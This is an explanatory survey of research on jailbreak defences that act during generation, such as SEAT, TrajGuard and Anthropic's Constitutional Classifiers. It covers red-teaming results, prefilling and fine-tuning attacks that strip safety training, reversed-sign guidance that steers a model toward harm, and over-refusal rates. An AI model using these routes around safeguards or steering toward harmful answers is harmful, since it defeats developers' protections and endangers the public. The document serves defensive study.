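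## Defending against jailbreaks during generation

Many jailbreaks disguise a harmful request as fiction, code or a cipher so that it gets past an input filter. The answer is harder to disguise because it has to contain something the attacker can use. A defence that checks the answer while the base model generates it can therefore catch requests that an input filter misses.

In *TrajGuard*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) observed this in the hidden states of several open-weight models. At the end of a jailbreak prompt, the hidden states resembled those for ordinary requests. As the model generated its answer, they moved toward those for openly malicious requests, almost at once in Vicuna-7B and after more than 37 tokens in Llama-2-7B. Checking only the prompts with Llama Guard 3 did not lower the success rate of cipher attacks on any of the four models tested, while reading hidden states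 during the answer lowered the average rate from 29% to 14%.

Controlling the start of the answer doesn't help much if the decision still depends on the prompt alone. *Gradient-Controlled Decoding* (Chiniya, Scaria and Chaturvedi, 2026) uses a detector to check the prompt. If the detector flags it, the software starts the answer with "Sorry, I can't" and lets the base model continue from there. The detector missed 27% of the unsafe prompts in ToxicChat, a set of user requests, and it flagged harmless questions such as "How do I whittle a knife?" The paper reports a false alarm rate on ToxicChat of 2.5% in its main comparison, but 7% to 15% in a later breakdown by model.

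### Why one alarming token should not end an answer

Defenses that check the answer as it is generated can refuse harmless requests in a new way. Suppose a user asks how to kill a process in Linux. The answer begins "Using the", and the most likely next word is "kill", the name of the command. A scorer that judges each token separately may rate "kill" as unsafe, and a system that acts on that rating will refuse the question.

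*Calibrating Inference Time Alignment with Sequence-level Risk Accumulation* (Tan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to motivate SEAT, a defence that refuses only when risk persists. The base model writes four answers, called branches, in parallel. At each step, SEAT takes each branch's top-p tokens (p = 0.8) and scores them all in one pass with the multi-branch reward model from Saffron-1. A sigmoid function turns each token's score into a safety probability s(v).

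SEAT next calculates how much of the base model's probability lies on unsafe tokens:

$$U_t=\sum_v p_t(v)\,\big(1-s_t(v)\big)$$

If "kill" has a probability of 0.7 and a safety of 0.1, it contributes 0.63. If the only other candidate has a probability of 0.1 and a safety of 0.9, it contributes 0.01, so U is 0.64. Because U weights each word by its probability, an unsafe word adds little to it if the base model is unlikely to write that word.

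The running risk R combines this figure with the risk so far:

$$R_t=\rho R_{t-1}+(1-\rho)U_t,\qquad R_0=0$$

SEAT sets ρ = 0.8, so each new token has a weight of one fifth in the running risk. The next table compares the Linux answer, which has one alarming token, with a harmful answer whose U stays at 0.72.

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux answer, U | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
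| Linux answer, R | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Harmful answer, U | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Harmful answer, R | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.53 |

If the limit is 0.5, a rule based on U refuses the Linux question at the third token. A rule based on R lets the Linux answer finish and stops the harmful one at the sixth token, five tokens later than the simpler rule would.

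SEAT converts each branch's risk R into a safety score S that falls as risk rises. Four-fifths of the score depends on the branch's own risk, and one-fifth on how that risk compares with the other branches'. SEAT refuses only if all four branches score below 0.75 at the same step. Otherwise it finishes and returns the branch with the highest score. Tan and colleagues found that using fewer branches led to more false refusals. If each branch had a 30% chance of failing on a harmless question, and the failures were independent, all four would fail less than 1% of the time. The actual rate would be higher because branches answering the same prompt tend to fail together.

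The published description is unclear about how the branches choose tokens. In the text, each branch samples its own tokens, but the pseudocode always adds the safest candidate, which would make all four branches identical.

Smoothing better separated harmful requests from neutral ones. U averaged 0.72 on 200 harmful prompts and 0.43 on 200 neutral prompts. Smoothing also reduced the share of steps at which the neutral prompt had the higher risk from 37% to 10%.

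Tan and colleagues also prove that, for the same limit on false refusals, smoothing lowers the upper bound on the rate of successful attacks. The theorem is of little practical use. With the measured averages and a 5% limit on false refusals, its formula puts the refusal threshold for R at about 1.25 or higher, even if the system checks the answer at only one step. R cannot exceed 1, so a system with that threshold would never refuse anything.

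### SEAT's results

The main tests used four attacks. GCG adds an optimised string to the prompt, PAIR has another language model rewrite the request repeatedly, DeepInception uses nested role-play, and AutoDAN evolves prompts by automated search. Two benchmarks, XSTest and OR-Bench, contain harmless requests that look dangerous. The first four columns of the table show successful attacks on Vicuna-7B, and the last two show its false refusals.

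| Defence | GCG | PAIR | DeepInception | AutoDAN | XSTest | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 0% | 88% | 100% | 90% | 22% | 96% |
| SafeDecoding | 4% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 62% | 100% |
| Retokenization | 44% | 84% | 100% | 78% | 30% | 78% |
| Self-Reminder | 38% | 46% | 100% | 85% | 32% | 97% |
| ICD | 72% | 40% | 100% | 80% | 15% | 100% |
| SmoothLLM | 10% | 82% | 100% | 82% | 38% | 74% |
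| Gradient Cuff | 6% | 42% | 100% | 34% | 37% | 55% |
| SCANS | 52% | 68% | 74% | 70% | 6% | 46% |
| SEAT | 2% | 0% | 6% | 0% | 3% | 9% |

Only SafeDecoding, which favours safer tokens at the start of the answer, was as hard to attack as SEAT, but it refused every harmless OR-Bench request. The contrast was similar on Llama-2-7B, where SEAT let through 2% to 8% of attacks and refused 10% of XSTest requests and 26% of OR-Bench requests. SafeDecoding let through at most 4% of attacks but refused 82% of XSTest requests and all OR-Bench requests.

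Most of the eight baselines alter or screen the prompt, so a method that reads the answer can beat them fairly easily. An appendix adds two defences that work during decoding. The stronger one, Alignment-Enhanced Decoding, let through 6% of GCG attacks and 10% of PAIR attacks on Vicuna, and refused 13% of XSTest prompts and 17% of OR-Bench prompts. SEAT still did better, but its lead was much smaller than in the main table.

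SEAT's reward model is derived from Llama Guard 1B, which was also used to judge whether attacks had succeeded. This overlap probably doesn't explain the result, because a separate judge, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, also rated nearly all of SEAT's answers as safe. However, each attack seems to have been tested on only about 50 prompts, since nearly all the attack success rates are multiples of 2%.

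The five base models that Tan and colleagues list are all old and small. Two are in the main comparison, and the others are Guanaco-7B, Falcon-7B and a 7-billion-parameter version of Dolphin. On those last three, SEAT reduced GCG's success from at least 90% to between 8% and 22%, but Tan and colleagues report neither baselines nor false refusals for them. Further tests used models with up to 13 billion parameters, so the results give no direct evidence about the much larger models that most people use now.

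SEAT is also sensitive to its refusal threshold. On two benchmarks not used to choose the threshold, SEAT let through 5% of attacks and refused 4% of harmless requests at a setting of 0.75. Attack success rose to 16% at 0.70, and false refusals rose to 17% at 0.80. Nobody has tested SEAT against an attacker who knows the threshold, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that such an attacker might exploit it.

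On a mix of mostly harmless requests, SEAT took 29.2 seconds per answer, compared with 23.3 seconds for ordinary greedy decoding. The four branches run in parallel, so computation increases more than waiting time. On harmful requests SEAT was slightly faster, because it stopped early.

### Steering and stopping

Steering changes the base model's next tokens, while stopping ends the answer, usually with a fixed refusal. SEAT does both, and its results suggest stopping provides most of the protection. The next table shows successful attacks on Vicuna.

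| System | GCG | PAIR | DeepInception | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unguided answer | 100% | 84% | 100% | 88% |
| Saffron-1, four branches | 80% | 82% | 82% | 84% |
| SEAT without refusals or smoothing | 70% | 76% | 82% | 64% |
| Full SEAT | 2% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

Without refusals, SEAT still returns its safest branch, but that branch is usually harmful. Steering can choose only among continuations that are likely under the base model, and a successful jailbreak may leave no safe ones among them. Refusals help in that case because the system can stop instead of choosing a harmful continuation.

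Smoothing helps prevent false refusals. When Tan and colleagues removed the comparison between branches, the false refusal rate on XSTest rose from 3% to 41%. When they also removed the smoothing, it rose to 93%.

Mistakenly correcting a harmless answer may change a few words, while mistakenly stopping it cuts off the rest. However, a system that only stops answers leaves the ones it doesn't stop exactly as the base model wrote them. Value-filtered decoding limits unnecessary corrections by calibrating its threshold on safe responses, and a developer could calibrate a stopping rule the same way.

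Stopping generation also poses a timing problem. The system can't take back text the user has already seen, and delaying the text until a check is complete makes the user wait.

### Reading the base model's own signals

Two defences from 2026 look for danger in the base model's probabilities or hidden states and stop the answer when they find it.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, noticed that jailbroken models sometimes add a warning after a harmful answer. Their method, SafeProbing, checks how likely such a warning is while the model is still generating the answer. It appends "Note that this is" to a copy of the unfinished answer and measures the probability that "illegal and unethical" comes next. This probability is low after a harmless passage. If the average log-probability per token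 of "illegal and unethical" rises above −2 (a geometric mean probability of about 13.5% per token), SafeProbing stops the answer and returns a refusal.

In SafeProbing, the original model writes the answer, and a version fine-tuned on about a thousand examples checks it at a random 20% of tokens. Averaged over seven attacks, the share of safe outcomes rose from 31.0% to 95.1% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 12.3% to 98.2% for Mistral-7B. The best competing defences reached 85.5% and 93.6%, respectively. SafeProbing refused 18 of XSTest's 250 harmless requests with Qwen and 11 with Mistral. Scores for mathematics and general answer quality barely changed.

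Checking during the answer was far more effective than checking at the end. Against AutoDAN-Turbo, a newer version of AutoDAN, 28.8% of Qwen's outcomes were safe with a single check of the finished answer, and 93.1% were safe with checks at 5% of tokens. The difference was smaller for Mistral, at 86.9% and 98.8%. One published example shows why checking at the end can fail. The warning was very likely in the middle of a harmful answer, but very unlikely after the answer's harmless closing remarks about prevention.

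Checking 20% of tokens made generation take 1.48 times as long, and checking 5% made it take 1.12 times as long. Results were less consistent on other models. Against DRA, an attack that disguises a request and has the model reconstruct it, SafeProbing produced safe outcomes 75% of the time with Llama-3.1-8B, 69% with Qwen3-8B and 61% with GLM-4-9B.

TrajGuard monitors the model's hidden states and needs no training beyond estimating two regions from 8,000 benign and 10,000 malicious instructions. At each token, it measures how much closer the hidden state is to the malicious region than to the benign one. It smooths this score over eight tokens, averages it over eight layers and then applies a running average like SEAT's. It pauses the answer when three scores in a row are above the threshold.

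When an alarm goes off, TrajGuard has a language model, by default the base model itself, judge the prompt and the text so far. TrajGuard stops generation if the verdict is "unsafe", and resets the risk score and continues if it is "safe". Without this check, false alarms on harmless test prompts rose by 18.4 percentage points.

The table gives the average success rate of 12 attacks, with GPT-4o as judge.

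| Base model | No defence | Qwen3Guard, prompts only | TrajGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52% | 7% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 8% | 4% |
| Mistral-7B | 75% | 9% | 10% |
| Vicuna-7B | 75% | 8% | 5% |

Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier from Alibaba's Qwen team, did nearly as well here while reading only prompts. A good input filter can therefore stop most of these attacks, and TrajGuard's advantage is mostly on disguised requests. Against DeepInception, TrajGuard let through 6% to 19% of attacks and Qwen3Guard 31% to 35%. Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on other examples of cipher and DeepInception attacks and used it as TrajGuard's judge, so that it read the unfinished answers as well as the prompts. Success rates fell to 0% to 6% for DeepInception and 4% to 10% for cipher attacks. Part of this improvement may come from the extra training on those two attacks.

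TrajGuard added 5.2 milliseconds per token. It called the judge about six times per hundred ordinary requests and 47 times per hundred XSTest requests. It intervened after 18 to 33 tokens for most attacks, but only after about 86 on average for DeepInception, enough for several sentences.

Both defences need access to the base model's internals or full probabilities. Liu and colleagues also warn that an attacker with full access to TrajGuard and the base model could in theory find answers whose hidden states stay in the benign region.

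### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

The defences above are research prototypes. The best-documented system in commercial use is Anthropic's. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes its original design, in which one classifier checks the prompt and another checks the answer as the model generates it. Language models write the classifiers' training examples, guided by a "constitution" that lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content.

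The output classifier is a language model with an added value head. At every token it predicts whether the *full* answer will be harmful, which makes it a cost-value model. If its score passes a threshold, the system stops sending text. As in FUDGE, every prefix in training gets the finished answer's label. Later in training, the prediction at each token becomes the highest score so far, because a stopped answer can't resume.

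Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would work on all ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody got all ten questions answered in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, so it was far too strict to use.

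An improved version, trained to block information on chemical weapons, reduced the success rate of machine-generated jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. It increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the compute required by 23.7%. No results from human red-teaming of this version were reported with these figures.

In a test on prompts from the red-teaming programme, 14% of attacks succeeded against safety training alone. Adding an input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. The input classifier may have done so well because its training included attempts to set up coded communication.

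The red-teaming also exposed a programming error outside the classifiers that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a response. One participant's apparent universal jailbreak depended on this error.

### The version that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5

A classifier that reads only the answer can miss content whose meaning depends on the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks that exploited this by having the model replace sensitive terms with harmless ones. Other attacks scattered a request through a longer text for the model to reassemble. The paper's new system therefore uses an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt.

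Running a large exchange classifier on every exchange takes a lot of compute, so the final version has two stages. A linear probe on Claude's hidden states scores every token with almost no extra compute, and a running average smooths the scores. If the average passes a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and a weighted combination of the two scores determines whether to block the answer. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage.

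The probe mainly detects harm that has begun to appear, whereas the 2025 classifier predicted how the answer would end. The probe's training gives most weight to the tokens where it is most confident of harm, so a harmless opening can keep a low score even if the answer later becomes harmful.

Cunningham and colleagues paid red-teamers to attack four versions. They counted a high-risk vulnerability when a single attack got a version to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

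| System | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is the clearest result. The evidence for greater robustness is weaker, because testers made the fewest attempts against the final system. At the earlier design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 vulnerabilities, and if attempts were independent, the chance of finding one or none would be about 12%. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours. For the version with two classifiers in sequence, participants in the paid programme also found none, but outside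 experts did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

Cunningham and colleagues write that the final system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. They measured its refusal rate during a month of shadow deployment, in which a system scores real traffic without affecting what users receive. The rate was 0.05%, or one refusal in 2,000 requests, but they don't report how many of those requests were harmless.

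The system stops answers rather than steering them. Cunningham and colleagues suggest future work that uses the classifier's signals in sampling, which would be guided decoding.

### Qwen3Guard's streaming version

Qwen3Guard also has a version that checks answers as they are generated. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety evaluation of Arabic language models, describes it as a classifier that labels the text so far as safe, controversial or unsafe after every token and identifies the type of harm. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the "controversial" label covers content whose safety depends on context or policy. Such content counts as unsafe under a strict setting and safe under a loose one.

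Unlike Anthropic's 2025 classifier, the streaming model is meant to detect the first point at which the text has *already* become unsafe. It raises an alarm only after two unsafe labels in a row, and the surrounding software can then stop the answer. If one label were enough, even a low error rate would cause many false alarms in long answers. For example, if each token had an independent 0.01% chance of being wrongly labeled unsafe, a 1,000-token answer would have a 9.5% chance of at least one false alarm.

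In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) argue for forecasting whether an unfinished answer will become harmful instead. To train their model, StreamGuard, they took many unfinished answers, had four language models write four continuations each per answer, and used the average harm score of the continuations as the target. They compared StreamGuard with the streaming version of Qwen3Guard on 813 unsafe responses and on the harmless responses in XSTest.

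| Model (8 billion parameters) | Stopped on time | Stopped late | Missed | False alarms on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, strict | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, loose | 88.7% | 1.7% | 9.6% | 5.4% |
| StreamGuard | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |

"On time" means by the end of the first sentence that annotators marked as unsafe, so a user could still see that whole sentence. StreamGuard missed fewer harmful answers, but this doesn't prove that forecasting is better, because the two models differ in base model and training data, and the non-streaming Qwen3Guard supplied StreamGuard's harm scores. At the next size down, StreamGuard again missed fewer harmful answers but had a higher false-alarm rate (6.0%) than the strict Qwen3Guard (4.9%).

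Labelling individual tokens for training is expensive. *Kelp* (2025) describes a streaming guard that needs labels only for whole responses, and reports better accuracy than Qwen3Guard-Stream on most datasets tested. *SentGuard* (2026) checks the answer after each sentence instead of each token. By stopping unsafe answers early, it saved an average of 64 to 451 tokens per answer, depending on the benchmark.

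The Qwen team has released the streaming model for others to run, but that doesn't show that any public service uses it. It is a separate model with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters that must process every token.

### Comparing rates of over-refusal

False-refusal rates from different studies are hard to compare, even on the same benchmark. Tan and colleagues searched Vicuna's answers for phrases such as "I cannot" and found that it refused 3% of XSTest prompts with SEAT. Liu and colleagues report a rate of 37% for Vicuna without any defence, to which TrajGuard adds 1.5 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues counted the requests that SafeProbing itself blocked. Kavumba and colleagues had StreamGuard classify existing harmless responses, so their rate excludes the base model's own refusals.

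Tan and colleagues' main table has no row for undefended models, so it can't show how many refusals each defence added. SEAT's very low refusal rate is surprising. In the paper's illustration, its reward model scores the word "Sorry" as very safe, so favouring safe tokens should make refusals more common.

XSTest consists of requests chosen to cause mistakes, so it is useful for finding weaknesses but a poor guide to how often ordinary users will be refused. Anthropic's figures for real traffic are a better guide, but they average over all subjects. Sharma and colleagues found that their improved classifiers caused a more noticeable rise in refusals on chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

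## Steering toward harmful output: testing, misuse and its limits

A scorer that predicts harm well enough to steer a model away from harmful output can also steer it toward such output, because the formulas for guided decoding don't depend on what the score means. Wang and colleagues define this family of methods by a guidance function and a "control condition", and they place no restriction on the condition.

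The exponential tilt multiplies each token's probability by e^λV, where V is the predicted chance of a safe ending. Suppose the scorer instead outputs the predicted chance of harm, U = 1 − V. Then

$$e^{-\lambda U}=e^{-\lambda}\,e^{\lambda V}$$

and the constant e^−λ disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. Subtracting predicted harm is therefore the same operation as adding predicted safety, and changing the sign of λ reverses both. In the locked-car example, λ = 2 lowered the chance of "Force" from 60% to 26%. With λ = −2 it rises to 86%, and the expected V falls from 0.485 to 0.30.

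Researchers have found that people who control a safety-trained open model's choice of tokens can steer it into harmful answers.

### How deep safety training goes

Safety training makes harmful answers less likely, but the softmax still gives every token a nonzero probability. The amount of protection depends on where in the answer the probability drops.

Suppose that before safety training, the first token of a harmful answer has a probability of 0.5, and the rest of the answer, given that token, has a probability of 0.01. Training lowers the first probability to 0.0001 and leaves the second unchanged. The whole answer is now 5,000 times less likely, and ordinary tests will almost never find it. But if the first token appears some other way, the rest of the answer still has a probability of 0.01.

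Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that real models are close to this extreme. They compared safety-trained versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with the base versions without safety training, token by token, on harmful answers. The KL divergence between the two versions was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. On 330 harmful instructions, the safety-trained Llama began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

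Those openings alone can prevent most harmful answers. The base version of Llama, with no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but only 2.1% when the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". Harmful openings had the opposite effect on the safety-trained Llama, which almost never answered harmfully on its own. It did so 42.1% of the time when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time when given 40. The average V fell from nearly 1 to about 0.58 within the first five tokens.

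Qi and colleagues trace this to the training data. People who write example answers don't write ones that start to comply and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own answers, and once it has learned to open with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening for training to penalise.

*Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) points out that shallow safety training also helps defenders, since a defence such as SafeDecoding can protect an answer by controlling only its first two tokens. The model's hidden states also seem to carry information about harm later in the answer, even when the model doesn't act on it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn into the middle of an unfinished answer. A simple linear classifier can use the hidden states at those tokens to separate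 harmful answers from harmless ones, and the separation improves as the answer gets longer.

### Two repairs

The first repair by Qi and colleagues trains the model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal that came after between zero and 100 tokens of a harmful answer. They mixed in ordinary instructions to keep the model useful. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

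| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens already harmful | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens already harmful | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, on HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, on AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Altered sampling settings, on HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model's win rate on AlpacaEval fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. The repair works best against the attack it most resembles, and almost one in five GCG attacks still succeeds. The repaired model also remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful examples.

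The second repair addresses fine-tuning. Six training steps on 100 harmful examples had raised the original Llama's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the probabilities of the first few tokens had changed most. Qi and colleagues therefore designed a training objective that keeps the probabilities of the first five tokens close to their original values. After full fine-tuning on the harmful examples, 4.6% of attacks succeeded, compared with 88.9% under the standard objective. The constraint made fine-tuning slightly less effective on one legitimate task, school mathematics, where Llama reached 37.4% accuracy instead of 41.7%. The new objective protects a company that fine-tunes models for its customers, but someone who has downloaded the weights can use the standard objective instead.

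*ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes safety training in current models as typically shallow. Its method trains a model to assess the user's intent before deciding whether to answer, which spreads the effect of training across the whole assessment. After the decision, the trained and untrained models become similar again, so the protection still depends on the assessment and decision.

### Measuring failures too rare to sample

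Steering a model toward harmful output has protective uses, such as measuring how often rare failures occur. A failure that occurs once in a million answers will occur about a thousand times in a billion, but a tester who draws 100,000 answers has a 90% chance of never seeing it.

A sampler q that favours harmful answers finds them much sooner. The tester can then correct for the bias by dividing each harmful answer's weight by the factor by which q has made that answer likelier:

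$$P(\text{harm})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\mathbf{1}\{y\text{ is harmful}\}\,\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{q(y)}\right]$$

This is importance sampling. Suppose the base model gives a harmful answer once in a million times and q gives one once in ten, with every harmful answer made 100,000 times as likely. A thousand draws from q then estimate the true rate to within about 10%, while ordinary sampling would need around 100 million draws for the same precision. If q never produces one kind of harmful answer that the base model can give, the estimate will be too low and nothing in the sample will show it.

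*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), by Wu and Hilton, studies a simplified version of the problem in which the model always picks its most probable next token. The task is to estimate how often a random input will make it pick a particular rare token. Two of the paper's methods search for inputs that trigger the token and then apply importance weights. A third, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), splits the model's internal activations into two parts and recombines them, so that n real examples give n² artificial ones. The two search methods had lower average error than QLD.

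*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) argues that that comparison overstates how well the search methods work. For probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, the searches often found no triggering input and returned an estimate of zero. The original scoring avoided this problem by first adjusting each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would have for a real failure.

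One method estimates the probability that a language model will produce a rare token by breaking that event into a series of more common ones. If each of six stages has a one-in-ten chance once the previous stage has occurred, the overall probability is one in a million, but a tester can estimate each stage's probability from a modest sample. The method starts with many activations typical of ordinary inputs, keeps those closest to producing the rare token, makes varied copies of them and repeats. It relies on a fitted model of typical activations, so errors in that model carry over to the estimate.

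When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method beat QLD on the one-layer and four-layer transformers and nearly tied with it on the two-layer one. When underestimates counted much more, QLD could do better because it tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu suggest that this bias may be preferable in an audit for catastrophic risk. All these tests concern single tokens in tiny models, which is far from estimating how often a large model will write a dangerous answer.

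### Sampling bad answers in order to train them away

The second protective use is training. Reinforcement learning lowers the probability of a bad answer directly only when the model happens to produce it, so progress slows as bad answers become rare. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, respond with RePULSe, which trains a second language model to find the bad answers that remain. Its target is

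$$\sigma(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p(y\mid x)\,e^{-\beta\,r(x,y)}$$

where p is the model in training, r the reward and β a positive constant. This is the exponential tilt over whole responses with the sign reversed. It favours answers that have a low reward but that p is still fairly likely to write.

Each training step uses answers from p itself to raise the average reward in the usual way. It also uses answers from the second model, reweighted to match the target more closely, as examples whose probability p should lower. The second model learns to cover many kinds of bad answer instead of concentrating on the worst one. Because the target changes along with p, the search shifts to other kinds once p has unlearned one.

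In a small experiment, DistilGPT2 completed a single prompt with at most two tokens, so Zhao and colleagues could calculate the exact total probability of a list of offensive words. Under standard reinforcement learning, this probability fell quickly and then levelled off. RePULSe kept reducing it to a much lower level, with nearly the same average reward.

SmolLM-135M and Llama-3.2-1B were then trained on 20,000 prompts, some of them adversarial. RePULSe gave a better trade-off between average performance and the share of very low-reward answers, although it made only half as many updates to p for the same number of samples. It also appeared to make GCG attacks less successful, but that test used only ten prompts.

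The reward model that guided the search also determined which answers counted as bad, so the experiment is circular in the same way as InferenceGuard's evaluation. Low reward is also an imperfect sign of harm, because nonsense and irrelevant replies tended to score low too. The researchers set a strict cutoff to exclude these replies, but it also excluded some bad answers. With a weaker KL penalty, where training takes longer to converge, standard methods did better than RePULSe when given twice as many passes over the data.

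The method leaves the developer with a second model trained to be harmful. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a capable version of this model could do serious damage if it leaked. They add that the method creates little new capability, because ordinary reinforcement learning on the negated reward would produce a similar model. A developer who uses the method at scale would still have to guard or delete the harmful model.

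### What access makes possible

Token-level guidance needs the model's weights or detailed token probabilities. The filter of Einbinder and colleagues also reads hidden states and redraws individual tokens. A provider that runs a model on its own servers can withhold this access and return only text. That doesn't prevent guidance that chooses among complete answers, which needs only the text. But the provider still sees each request, can limit the number of requests and can run its own classifiers on every answer.

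Publishing the weights permanently gives up these controls, because nobody can recall the copies. Safety then depends on how well the model resists modification, and the evidence on that is discouraging. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, mostly fine-tuning, with 40 trial configurations for each pair of model and attack. It scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. It counted only attacks that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by no more than a tenth.

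Every model scored at least 0.74 under its worst attack, and the undefended models with seven to eight billion parameters scored 0.86 to 0.90. In preliminary tests, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to tamper with. Published defences mostly failed. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the model it defended had an MMLU-Pro accuracy of only 18% before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. With tuning, a defence called Booster cut Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07 under a much weaker attack, but no defence withstood the full-strength attack.

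Hossain and colleagues found that someone with a model's weights can remove most of its refusals by fine-tuning. The modified model then runs at normal speed without a scorer. Reversed guidance is therefore another way to get a result that fine-tuning already makes possible, although the study did not test guidance by a value model.

### What the base model never learned

Guidance redistributes probability among the base model's possible continuations, so it can't supply missing facts. Suppose a model has no information about a safe's four-digit code and assigns equal probability to all 10,000 possibilities. A scorer that detects harm will give every code the same score, because revealing any of them would seem equally harmful. Only a scorer that contained information about the correct code could pick it out, and that information would then come from the scorer, not the base model.

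A model with a high harm score is not necessarily competent, either. When Hossain and colleagues removed their limit on how much ability the model could lose and maximised harmfulness alone, full fine-tuning reduced Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18%. The resulting model scored as harmful but might have been of little practical use.

Developers can exploit this limit by removing dangerous material before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. One version of their filter removed every document flagged by a list of keywords, about 8% of the main training set. In another, a small classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents first. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training and did no measurable damage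 to unrelated abilities.

The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the filtered-out material, more than ten times as much as models with the best earlier safeguards. The comparison included circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful topics. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text was enough to undo circuit breaking, but it didn't restore the filtered knowledge.

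O'Brien and colleagues also report where filtering fails:

- Filtered models could use dangerous information placed in the prompt, as a search tool might do. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences survived fine-tuning and supplied information together.
- Filtering seems to work for precise knowledge but not for tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can pick up from almost any text. Reversed guidance toward abuse or manipulation would therefore lose little.
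- Training on deliberately false documents about the topic gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and often raised the filtered models' test scores.

They concede that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, since anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run more. They expect good training data to be the real obstacle, and note that the dataset they used and its tests cost over $200,000 to produce. The models were weak for their size, and the tests used multiple-choice questions about harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge.

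Filtering individual tokens may work better than discarding whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Their largest model with medical tokens filtered out predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. The effect grew with scale. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams and did slightly worse in biology.

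Restoring the missing ability took 13 times as much fine-tuning text as undoing an established unlearning method. But larger models needed less text relative to their original training, so this protection may weaken at larger scales. Rathi and Radford also found that a simple probe on the filtered models' hidden states separated medical tokens from others nearly as well as on unfiltered models, even though the filtered models hadn't learned medicine. A developer could therefore combine filtering with a scorer that detects the subject. The filtered models were worse, though, at telling one branch of medicine from another.

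Practice is less advanced than these experiments. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for personal data and for sexual or otherwise unsuitable content, but lists filters for individual harms as future work.

### Should developers publish safety scorers?

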